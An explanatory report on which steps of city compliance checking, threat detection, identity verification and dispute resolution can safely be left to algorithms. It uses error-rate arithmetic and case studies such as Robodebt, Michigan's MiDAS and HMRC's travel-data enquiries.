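# Automating compliance checks, dispute resolution and identity verification in city digital systems: what can safely be delegated to algorithms

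## What cities are being asked to automate

City governments do a lot of small-scale legal work. Their staff check whether shops, buildings and vehicles comply with local rules, and watch for fraud and attacks on public systems. They also handle objections from residents who think the city has made a mistake, and verify the identity of permit applicants. Software has done parts of this work for decades. The newer proposal is to run all of it through shared digital platforms, where artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the work and sometimes acts on its own results.

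How much of this a city can safely delegate depends on the step. Delegation means letting a system's output take effect, in whole or in part, without a person deciding the matter afresh. The same app may read the expiry date on a permit and judge whether the holder had a good excuse for letting it lapse, but these are different kinds of task.

### The citiverse programme

One of the main promoters of such platforms is an international "citiverse" programme. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications), the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC, which supplies IT services to UN bodies) and Digital Dubai, the Dubai government's digital authority, launched it on 14 June 2024. ITU's *Citiverse Use Case Taxonomy Overview* (2025) defines a citiverse as a set of linked virtual worlds that mirror physical places and stay synchronised with them. The programme's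 emphasis has since moved from virtual reality towards AI. It was called the Global Initiative on Virtual Worlds and AI, but its current ITU web page, *Global Initiative on AI, Digital Twins and Virtual Worlds*, lists AI first.

*AI, Spatial Intelligence and the AI-Enabled Citiverse* (Dell'Accio, Enyioha and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from 20 UN bodies for ministers and mayors, describes the platform as a stack of layers. Sensors, cameras, phones and vehicles in the bottom layer produce data, which the city combines with its departments' existing records. AI looks for patterns in the combined data, and a further layer ties each result to a place. The top layer contains digital twins, computer models of the city that are kept up to date with live data and that planners can use to test a policy before adopting it. The briefing also foresees actuators, devices that automatically change something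 in the physical world in circumstances the city has approved beforehand. It asks for these to have human oversight, safety thresholds, liability arrangements, audit trails and a way to reverse their actions.

More than 70 partners support the programme. Officials from Valencia, Tampere and Querétaro sit on its executive committee with ministers from Tanzania and Kenya. According to UNICC's *Call for Comments* (2025), Google Cloud co-leads the work on security and trust, and the consultancy Capgemini contributed to the programme's strategic blueprint. Some partners therefore sell what the programme recommends. Its publications are non-binding guidance for cities, and their disclaimers attribute the opinions to the authors alone.

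Supporters argue mainly that automation saves money and time. Szorenyi and Jimenez (2026), in *The Transformative Power of the AI-Enabled Citiverse*, expect more efficient municipal services, cheaper maintenance and simpler access for residents. They also count fraud detection among the public benefits of AI, but they give no figures for any of these benefits. ITU's blueprint, *AI-Enabled Citiverse*, argues that if software takes over repetitive paperwork, public servants can spend their time on people and on hard problems. It adds that people who get quick and personal service from private firms want the same from the city.

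Supporters of automated decisions often add two arguments that the citiverse publications barely develop. The first is speed. An office that receives more applications than its staff can read builds up a backlog, and someone who waits eight months for a permit loses eight months of income even if the answer is yes. The second is consistency. Two inspectors may treat the same shop differently, and one inspector may be stricter on some days than on others, whereas a program with fixed rules gives the same output for the same input. Both arguments have force, but consistency also means that a mistake in the program affects everyone in the same position.

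Much of the promotional case is about urgency. ITU's blueprint warns of a "staggering cost of inaction", and Dell'Accio and colleagues tell leaders that those who wait will inherit systems that others designed. These predictions about competition between cities and dependence on vendors may be right, but they have little bearing on whether software should decide a particular case.

### Four jobs and a food stall

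An invented case shows where automation comes in. Dorina sells dumplings from a market stall. Her permit, held in the city's app, lets her trade until nine in the evening. One Friday at 9.20 a street camera photographs the stall with its lamps on and a man at the counter, and the next morning the app shows a fine of 150 euros for trading out of hours. Dorina had stopped serving at nine, and the man was her brother, helping her pack up.

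Identity verification came first, months earlier, when Dorina applied for the permit. The app compared a photograph of her face with the one on her identity card. This job produces an identity match, a conclusion that two pieces of evidence belong to the same person. The app makes a lighter check each time she logs in. Everything else the platform does to Dorina relies on these matches being right.

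A compliance check produces a finding that certain facts satisfy or break a rule, so a finding has a factual part and a legal part. Here the finding is that the stall was trading at 9.20 under a permit that ended at 9.00. The platform applied the right rule to incorrect facts.

On Saturday Dorina borrows her brother's phone to look at the fine, and while she is logged in she updates her bank details. Within the hour, security software detects an unfamiliar device and a changed account number. Thieves leave the same pattern, so the software locks her out. Threat detection produces an alert, which means that something may be wrong and somebody should look. The alert establishes nothing about Dorina, but the lock that follows keeps her from the form she could use to object to the fine.

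Once Dorina is back in, the app offers to halve the fine if she drops her objection. A dispute can end in a settlement, which both sides accept, or in a ruling, which binds them even if they don't. If Dorina takes the offer, nobody decides whether she was trading, but if she refuses, a person or an algorithm has to.

### How far the documents cover these jobs

Threat detection gets the most concrete treatment. ITU's *AI-Enabled Citiverse* (2026), the public safety volume of the programme's use cases, describes AI that picks out anomalies in sensor data streams and computer vision that searches surveillance footage for developing hazards. It also includes simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which it places at the pilot stage. In the 2026 report *Foundational Capabilities for Cities in the Age of AI*, Sepasgozar, Fabricius and colleagues add plans for responding to AI-accelerated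 attacks and AI-assisted scanning for weaknesses in the city's own systems. They want cities to define thresholds for sending alerts and rules for escalating them, but they don't specify where a threshold should lie or how many false alarms a city should tolerate.

*Foundational Capabilities* also covers digital identity at length. It says cities should be able to verify residents, organisations and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), with options including biometric checks and credentials that residents hold themselves. It asks cities to keep alternatives available so that secure access does not exclude people, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Identity for AI agents is unsettled enough that ITU has created a focus group on it, which is scheduled to meet for the first time in November 2026, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for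 autonomous AI agents*.

The documents are vague about compliance, partly because the word's meaning changes from one to the next. Dell'Accio and colleagues list "compliance checking" among the uses of AI agents by national governments, without naming the rules or the people to whom they would apply. The same briefing mentions parking enforcement only as an example of routine work from which a city may need to redeploy staff. The 2025 overview mentions compliance with building codes as a topic. *City Leader's Field Guide*, a self-assessment for mayors by Zhang, Dell'Accio and colleagues, treats compliance risk as the city's own legal exposure. The city administration volume, ITU's *AI-Enabled Citiverse*, includes permits and licences in its scope, but its ten use cases run from waste collection to air quality, and none is about enforcing a rule against a resident. The blueprint promises "autonomous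 responses to routine municipal friction points", which could cover either a work order for a blocked drain or Dorina's fine.

None of the nearly 50 use cases in the programme's map concerns settling or deciding disputes. Sepasgozar and colleagues come closest in a clause saying that cities using predictive models should give citizens a way to challenge predictions that affect them. They do not say who would hear the challenge, how quickly, or with what power to change the result.

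How the programme chose its use cases may help to explain the gap. Experts scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on four criteria: contribution to the UN's development goals, scalability, impact and feasibility. They then rated the risks in four categories: public safety, stakeholder acceptance, data privacy and security, and finance and operations. No category is specifically for wrong decisions about individuals. This omission is reasonable for a waste-collection tool but serious for a system that issues penalties.

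### Rules, learned models and decisions

Two distinctions matter for everything a city might automate, and discussions of "AI in government" often confuse them. The first is how the software works. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote out, such as "if a stall is trading after the closing time on its permit, record a violation". Anyone who can read the rule can trace the result. A learned model gets its behaviour from patterns in data. Engineers might show it thousands of photographs of stalls, labelled "trading" or "closed", until it can estimate the probability that a stall in a new photograph is trading. Nobody wrote down what trading looks like, and the model may have learned to rely on lamps and on people standing at counters. Large language models, which produce text and power chatbots, are learned models too.

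Many practical systems combine learned models with rules. In Dorina's case, a learned model judged from the picture that the stall was open, and a rule then compared 9.20 with nine o'clock. The app would show her only the rule, which is faultless. The mistake is in the model's judgement about the photograph, which the system passed to the rule as fact.

The other distinction is between decision support and automated decisions. Decision support is output that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. An automated decision takes effect with no meaningful human involvement, meaning no review by someone who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. The distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A ten-line program that mails out parking fines makes automated decisions, while an advanced language model that drafts a memo for a judge provides decision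 support, provided the judge weighs the memo before deciding.

### Three levels of autonomy

Sepasgozar and colleagues come closest to saying how much a city should delegate. Citing a World Economic Forum article on AI agents, they distinguish three levels of autonomy by when a person becomes involved.

- Fully supervised: AI recommends and a human decides. An inspector would look at the photograph of the stall, and no fine would reach Dorina until the inspector had approved it.
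- Human-on-the-loop: AI acts while a human monitors it and can override it. The fine would go out at once. It would stand unless a supervisor watching the stream of cases happened to pick it out.
- Autonomous with audit: AI acts independently and a human reviews its actions afterwards. An auditor might draw Dorina's fine in a sample a month later, by which time she may have paid it.

Only the first level is decision support, and only if the inspector considers each case. An inspector who approves 400 fines in a shift is barely deciding any of them. The second level depends on people noticing a machine's errors as they happen, and whether they do is an empirical question.

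The levels are useful terms, but the report doesn't assign any tasks to them. It calls for human oversight of "high-impact uses" without listing any, and advises cities to match autonomy to context, risk and "institutional maturity". The last criterion is odd from a resident's point of view, because the same fine could get a human decision in one city and an audit in the next just because the second city has a more experienced IT department.

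Dell'Accio and colleagues write that before approving AI in services such as traffic, benefits or permits, a mayor should require a review of the algorithm's transparency, a public consultation and a fallback plan, and should consider suspending any rollout that cannot meet those conditions. They also call for mandatory thresholds above which a human must take part, but do not say where the thresholds should be. Zhang and colleagues treat formally adopted AI principles as a prerequisite, but a city without them loses only one point on their twelve-question test and can still qualify for city-wide rollout with the other eleven.

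There are good reasons to run different jobs on one platform at different levels of automation. An attacker who has taken over an account may empty it in minutes, so a lock that waits for a human decision can come too late. A stall that stayed lit until 9.20 is less urgent, and the inspector can look at the photograph on Monday. Errors also differ in how easily they can be undone. If software picks a poor route for the refuse trucks, the city wastes some fuel and an audit can correct the route the following week. The lock on Dorina's account may need to take effect before anyone reviews it, but if the review comes after the deadline for her objection, lifting the lock does not give her back the chance to contest the fine.

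## How error rates behave at the scale of a city

Software that locks accounts or issues fines before anyone has reviewed the case will sometimes be wrong. Whether a city can accept that depends on how often the software penalizes people who did nothing wrong and how often it misses real violations. A single figure from a supplier, such as "99% accurate", combines both kinds of mistake, and what it means for residents depends on how common violations are.

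A false positive is a person or event that the system wrongly flags, like Dorina's stall. A false negative is a real violation or threat that it misses. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. Many learned models produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the threshold is the score above which the system flags or acts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is the figure that matters to a resident who has just been fined, because it is the chance that a flag like theirs is right.

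### How 99% accuracy can mean 9% precision

Suppose a city runs 1,000,000 checks in a year and 0.1% of them involve a real violation. If the software catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases, it catches 990 of the 1,000 violations, misses 10, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent cases. About 9% of its 10,980 flags are correct.

The supplier can still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, since the software was right in 990,000 of the million checks. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

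If b is the base rate, s the share of violations that the system catches and f the share of innocent cases that it flags, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

With s at 99% and f at 1%, precision changes with the base rate as follows.

| Base rate | Correct flags per million checks | False flags per million checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
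| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The software is identical in every row. A city that tests it on shops with a bad record, where one in ten breaks the rules, will be pleased with the results, but most flags will be false when it extends the checks to everyone.

For nine flags in ten to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the supplier would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this point about detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and few reached 1 in 1,000.

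Queensland's roadside cameras use image recognition to look for drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. In 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). (The AI can assess the same photograph for both offences, so these are not counts of drivers.) The reviewers sent 137,000 possible offences to the state revenue office, where two officials looked at each one, and the office issued 114,000 fines. About 4% of the AI's flags ended in a fine. The share is low partly by design, because more human review allows more checks on the AI while engineers improve it. The system spared the reviewers from checking 98.7% of the assessments, but if it had issued fines by itself, it would have acted on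 more than 2.5 million flags that the reviewers rejected.

### Where to set the threshold

A city can raise precision by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a set number of suspicious attributes. As that number rises, false flags fall very fast, while the system still catches most real targets. Once the number exceeds what a typical target would match, detections fall too.

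The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the rule of choosing whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a violation, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person and C_FN the cost of leaving a real violation alone. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

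(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, but it can be much lower. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate because the loss would be so large if it weren't.

Some invented costs show how far apart two thresholds can be. Suppose a needless reminder to renew a permit wastes 1 euro of the recipient's time, while a lapse that nobody mentions costs 30 euros to sort out later. The threshold is 1/31, about 3%, so a list of flags that is only 9% right is good enough for sending reminders. Now suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit costs a family 600 euros in late rent and bank charges, and a missed overpayment costs the city 200. The threshold becomes 600/800, or 75%, and the same list is useless. (The 9% is an average, and the rule applies to each case's own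 probability, so a few of the flags might still qualify.)

The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a model's score may not be one. Engineers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of violations and innocent cases, because violations are otherwise too rare to learn from. Elkan proved a formula for converting such scores to a different base rate. It converts a score of 99% from a model trained on equal numbers to a probability of 9% in a city where one case in a thousand is a violation.

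In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, took severe action on weak evidence. It used airline travel data to look for people still claiming child benefit after moving abroad, and suspended their payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that 38% of the matches in the first 23,794 enquiries were ineligible claimants, against 54% in the pilot. During the pilot, experienced staff first searched tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. HMRC dropped that check from the start of the process because it had only temporary staff and thought the check too complicated for them. HMRC, however, attributes the lower rate to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone.

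HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face a small administrative burden, which amounts to assuming a very low C_FP, but some families reported a sudden loss of income. An agency that sets C_FP has an obvious reason to underestimate it, because the harm falls on other people. A flag that is right four times in ten is a decent reason to ask someone about their eligibility but a poor reason to stop their payments. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

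### One fault in every case

Two systems with the same expected error rate can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose clerks decide a million cases, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The city can expect about 10,000 errors, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. Suppose instead that a program decides the cases and has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million, and a million is more than any complaints office has the staff to handle.

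Most real faults fall between these extremes and affect everyone who shares some feature. HMRC's travel data showed a departure but no return for people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that only 82 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received enquiries were ineligible. In New York, AI cameras on two bus routes wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, and more than 870 of those were in legal parking spots, NBC New York reported. The causes included mistakes in mapping the kerb. One driver, Han, received about a dozen wrong tickets, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). Random clerical errors would almost never affect the same person that often.

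Bad input data has the same effect. Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people based on incomplete information. Australia's welfare agency likewise repeated a single mistake across its caseload when it averaged people's annual income over fortnights.

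A very low error rate can make a shared fault harder to find. On some English motorways, a delay between variable speed signs and cameras led to about 2,650 false detections in more than 6 million camera activations over four years, or fewer than two a day (National Highways, 2025, *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*). The fault came to light after one driver challenged a speeding offence (Lightwood, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, ministerial statement to parliament). Police forces then cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, including those of drivers the fault had not affected. An independent review found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*). In November 2026 the Home Office withdrew its approval of the camera type, which put 154 cameras out of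 use (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*).

An advantage of shared faults is that engineers can fix them once and list everyone affected. When a design fault gave 1,842 Queensland drivers double penalty points, the state could promise to reverse all of them, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar case for using one algorithm across a field such as hiring, because discrimination may be easier to trace to a single ranking.

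Hedden and Raghavan also answer the worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives that worry some experimental support, describing tests in which systems with shared training data concentrated their bad outcomes on the same individuals. Their reply is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates will go without, whichever algorithms employers use. This is right about jobs, but it doesn't apply to most city decisions. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply fails where everyone above a fixed score succeeds, and permits and benefits work roughly like that. The number of fines isn't fixed either, so a bad algorithm can produce more of them.

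### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Software can also abstain, leaving a doubtful case for a person to decide. Computer scientists call this a reject option, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys the research on it.

The cost rule can also determine when the software should abstain and refer a case to a person. Let C_R be the cost of a human review, and assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. Review is the cheapest choice when C_R is smaller than both (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN, which means that p lies between C_R/C_FN and 1 − C_R/C_FP. In the benefit example, if a review costs 20 euros, the software would leave cases below 10% alone, stop payments above about 97% and send everything in between to a person. Without review, it would stop payments from 75% upwards.

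Abstention only helps when the software's mistakes get doubtful scores. If a map wrongly marks a parking space as a bus lane, a clear photograph of a car parked there will get a high score and no reviewer will see the case. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they are expensive, so a city short of staff will be tempted to narrow the range of scores it sends them.

### "The machine errs less than officials"

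Supporters of delegation can fairly answer that officials make mistakes too. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that digital algorithms should be judged by whether they work better than the "human algorithms" of present-day administration, not by whether they are perfect. Present-day administration makes many errors. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the SNAP food benefit programme, reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026).

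Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. On the same cases, the software makes fewer errors than officials do.
2. Those cases have right answers that somebody can establish, so it is possible to count the errors.
3. An error by the software does no more harm, on average, than an error by an official.
4. People on the wrong end of a software error have as good a chance of getting it corrected.

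If all four are true, delegation reduces harm, and a city that refuses it is choosing to wrong more people.

The first premise needs a test that compares software with people on the same cases, and the software can do worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judges with the score or with a large language model made accuracy worse. Language models have improved greatly since then, but only another test of this kind could show whether they would now be more accurate than the judges. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on such tools, separates three questions: how well software predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and how it changes what judges decide. Suppliers' accuracy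 figures cover only the first. A city also has to deploy the same system that it tested. HMRC's pilot combined data matching with experienced staff and a check of tax records, so its results were weak evidence of how well data matching would work without them.

Governments can count errors in many benefit programs. US states re-examine about 50,000 SNAP household files a year, and the USDA rechecks about half of them, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA: FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. In Britain, specialists at the Department for Work and Pensions recheck a sample of claims, and the department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* separates official error from fraud and claimants' mistakes. Cities could test software on samples like these. But no sample will show whether Dorina had a good enough excuse for a late renewal. People also disagree about whether a judge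 who departs from the letter of the law has made an error, so an "error rate" on such questions only measures disagreement with whoever supplied the answers.

Even when a case has a definite answer, that answer can arrive late, so early error rates can mislead. Among the cases HMRC had closed, the share of ineligible claimants was 8% in December 2025, 41% in February and 39% by July. Based on the December figure, the system would have seemed wrong about nine times out of ten.

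The premise about harm fails when software and officials make different kinds of mistake. Software that makes 8,000 errors, all of them wrongful fines, is hardly an improvement on officials who make 10,000 errors, nearly all of them missed violations. The SNAP figure adds overpayments to underpayments, so it can't settle a comparison like this. Error counts also ignore severity, since a clerk's 20-euro miscalculation and a program's false accusation of fraud each count as one error.

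Han first tried to correct the errors by fighting his tickets in court, without much success. He received letters of apology after a local television station took up his story. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled within Europe a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. An inspector at the stall, by contrast, could have heard Dorina explain that she was packing up. But officials can be stubborn too, and automation can speed up corrections. By mid-November 2025, HMRC had automatically restored payments to around 40% of eligible claimants. So cities have to check this premise, like the others, for each system. Coglianese and Lai themselves want agencies to proceed case by case and to show that software would improve on the status quo.

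### Conditions for delegation

A city that wants to delegate a step can turn these premises, together with the cost rule, into conditions to check beforehand.

- The question has a determinate answer, one that two careful people with the same file would both reach.
- The city has measured the error on its own cases and at the real base rate. It has counted false positives and false negatives separately, and looked at groups as well as the average. HMRC's overall precision of 39% concealed a figure of 10% in Northern Ireland.
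- The stakes are limited, both for one person and for the city if a fault hits everyone at once.
- The city can reverse the action before it does lasting harm. Backdated benefits don't undo an eviction.
- Correction works. A resident can reach someone with the power to change the result, and a successful challenge leads staff to search for the same fault in other cases.

Strength on one condition can sometimes make up for weakness on another. A permit reminder needs little precision, because a wrong one does almost no harm. But high accuracy doesn't make up for poor correction of errors. The English motorway cameras had a tiny error rate, and the fault still lasted four years.

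## Applying written rules by software

A question is most likely to have a definite answer when a city has a written rule that settles it, such as a rule that restaurants must have a current fire certificate. Governments have used computers to apply such rules for decades, mostly with programs that don't use machine learning. Some of the worst failures of automated government came from these programs. In two of those failures, a central fault was an arithmetic division that anyone could have checked on paper.

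### From a rule to a penalty

A compliance check has six steps.

1. Choose the rule. The city works out which rules applied to this person on that date. For Dorina's stall, these are her permit, the market bylaw and any extension of hours for a festival.
2. Encode it. Someone turns the text into conditions that a program can test.
3. Obtain the facts. They may come from a camera, a database, an inspector or the person concerned.
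4. Apply the rule to the facts.
5. Issue the finding, such as "trading after closing time".
6. Impose the consequence, which may be a reminder, a fine or the loss of a permit.

Computers rarely fail at step 4. Choosing the wrong rule or encoding it badly is an error in law. Misreading a photograph or using an out-of-date record is an error in fact. Imposing a penalty that the finding doesn't justify, such as a fine where the rules allow only a warning, is an error in consequence. A city needs to know which kind of error has occurred, because a better camera, for example, won't fix an error in law.

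### Encoding a closing time

"Rules as code" means writing a rule in a form that a computer can run, ideally while lawyers are still drafting the legal text. Every department can then use one official version, instead of relying on each supplier's reading of the bylaw. Dorina's closing time might look like this:

```
IF   the stall is trading
AND  the time is later than the closing time on its permit
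THEN record a violation
```

To make these three lines run, a programmer has to settle questions that the council may never have discussed. If a customer orders at 8.58 and pays at 9.01, was the stall trading at 9.01? Which permit counts if the city changed the hours that week? Having to answer such questions is one of the better reasons to write the code early, while the council can still amend the text.

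"Trading" also needs a definition. If the council defines it as "offering food for sale or taking payment", the photograph of Dorina's stall doesn't show trading, because it shows lamps and a man at the counter. If the city had encoded the rule carefully, it would have seen that it needed different evidence before it could fine her.

Once the code exists, lawyers can write test cases, such as a sale at 8.59, at 9.01, or at 9.30 during a festival, and give the answer they expect for each. Programmers can rerun the tests whenever the council changes the rule. This is an advantage over a manual for inspectors, which nobody can test in the same way.

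### "Within a reasonable time"

Now suppose the bylaw adds that a trader must clear the pitch within a reasonable time after closing. The code is just as short:

```
IF   the pitch is not clear
AND  the time since closing is longer than a reasonable time
THEN record a violation
```

This program can't run because "a reasonable time" has no value that a computer can look up. The programmer can work around this in a few ways, but each changes something.

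The simplest way to program a word like "reasonable" is to replace it with a number, say 30 minutes. This creates a new rule, written by the programmer instead of the council. It will penalise a trader whose cart lost a wheel and excuse one who spent 29 minutes chatting. The programmer could add exceptions for broken wheels, heavy rain and sudden illness, but the council chose "reasonable" because nobody can list every excuse in advance. Engineers could instead train a model on inspectors' past decisions. The model would predict what inspectors usually said rather than judge whether this trader's reason was good, and it would have few similar decisions to draw on when the reason was new.

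The remaining option is for the program to refer the case to an officer. The city can still automate part of the work by using the 30-minute limit only in the trader's favour. The program closes the case if the pitch was clear in time, and otherwise an officer hears the trader's explanation.

A council may also choose a fixed limit. Legislators often do, since a driver can obey a speed limit more easily than an instruction to drive at a sensible speed. A fixed limit is predictable and cheap to enforce, but it produces some unfair results. The council should make that choice openly rather than leave it to whoever writes the software.

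### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) puts a version of this distinction into law. An authority may fully automate a binding decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

Discretion is a choice about the outcome. If the law says that an authority "may" revoke a permit, somebody has to decide whether to revoke this one. An authority has a margin of assessment when courts largely let it judge whether the conditions for acting hold, as they do with examiners who grade an exam.

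Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices by software alone, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Households generally pay a flat fee per home, so these notices usually require little judgment.

The German test would leave a city with two gaps. It covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't restrict software that prepares a decision for an official to approve. It also doesn't exclude every rule that contains a vague term. German courts normally review the meaning of a term like "reasonable" in full, so the term alone gives the authority no margin of assessment. Section 35a would therefore let a program apply such a rule even though the program may be unable to do so.

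An agency can adopt a policy in advance to guide how officials use their discretion. But if it programs that policy into software with no way to consider exceptions, it has turned "may" back into "must".

Australia's employment department and its welfare agency did this by accident. Job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to apply for jobs. Until 2022 the law said that, after enough failures without a reasonable excuse, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then gave the decision-maker discretion, which required considering the person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the computer system went on cancelling payments automatically. It cancelled the payments of 964 people unlawfully before the department paused such decisions in July 2024.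 Another 45 people then lost their payments under a related section of the law before the department paused decisions under that section in September.

The code was correct when programmers wrote it. The Ombudsman found that the department had not consulted its own operational teams or the welfare agency enough while drafting the amendment, and that quality checks in both bodies missed the error. Cities often amend their bylaws, so they need someone whose job is to find the affected code before each amendment takes effect.

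### Building plans

Building codes contain many requirements that software can check, such as the minimum width of a corridor or the distance between a house and the edge of its plot. Singapore has worked on automated plan checking since the 2000s. Its current platform, CORENET X, takes designs as three-dimensional models with labeled parts, so a program can find a door and measure it. In 2025, Los Angeles began offering an AI plan checker from the Australian company Archistar to people rebuilding after that January's fires. Applicants can use it to look for problems before they submit their plans, and city staff still issue the permits.

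Both governments promote these tools mainly as a way to save time. Faster approval matters a lot to a family without a house, but it doesn't show that the checks are accurate. Measuring accuracy would require an independent check of the same plans for violations the software missed. The software also depends on correct labels. If an architect labels a fire exit as an ordinary door, the program may apply the wrong width requirement and pass the plan.

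Checking before submission is a sensible place to start, because mistakes at that stage do little harm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of the architect's time, and staff have a chance to catch a missed violation later. If the city let the software issue the permit, a building could go up with the violation in it.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't, the scheme determined that the person owed a debt.

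Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and reports every dollar. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no income. This creates a debt under, for example, a simplified benefit that pays A$700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct benefit per fortnight | Benefit based on the average |
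|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights with work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$300 |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$700 | A$300 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 | A$9,100 | A$7,800 |

Her reported income for the year matches the tax records exactly, but under averaging she appears to have been overpaid A$400 in each fortnight without work, or A$5,200 in total. Even if the agency credited her with the A$300 that the average implies for each fortnight she worked, she would still appear to owe A$1,300.

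Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that using average earnings at all was a legal error, because the statute requires the amount a person actually earned in each fortnight. The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging.

The factual error was to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission into the scheme, gives students as another example in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).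 Their earnings are unlikely to be level across a tax year because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

A mismatch might still have been a fair reason to ask a question, but the consequence was wrong because the system treated an unanswered question as a debt. When people did not respond or gave incomplete information, the system filled the gaps with averages, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman had described early in the scheme. People then had to disprove a debt that the government had never established. The government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

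Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of the debts were real. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the judge in 2021 thought their legal claims were weak. Data matching could find real overpayments when someone then established the facts.

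The scheme continued even though tribunals had rejected averaging in many individual cases and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. A person who won at the tribunal could escape their own debt, but the program kept applying the same formula to everyone else.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged wages too. Employers reported each worker's quarterly wages, and the agency asked them to break the total down by week. If an employer didn't, the agency's program, MiDAS, divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned wages in all 13.

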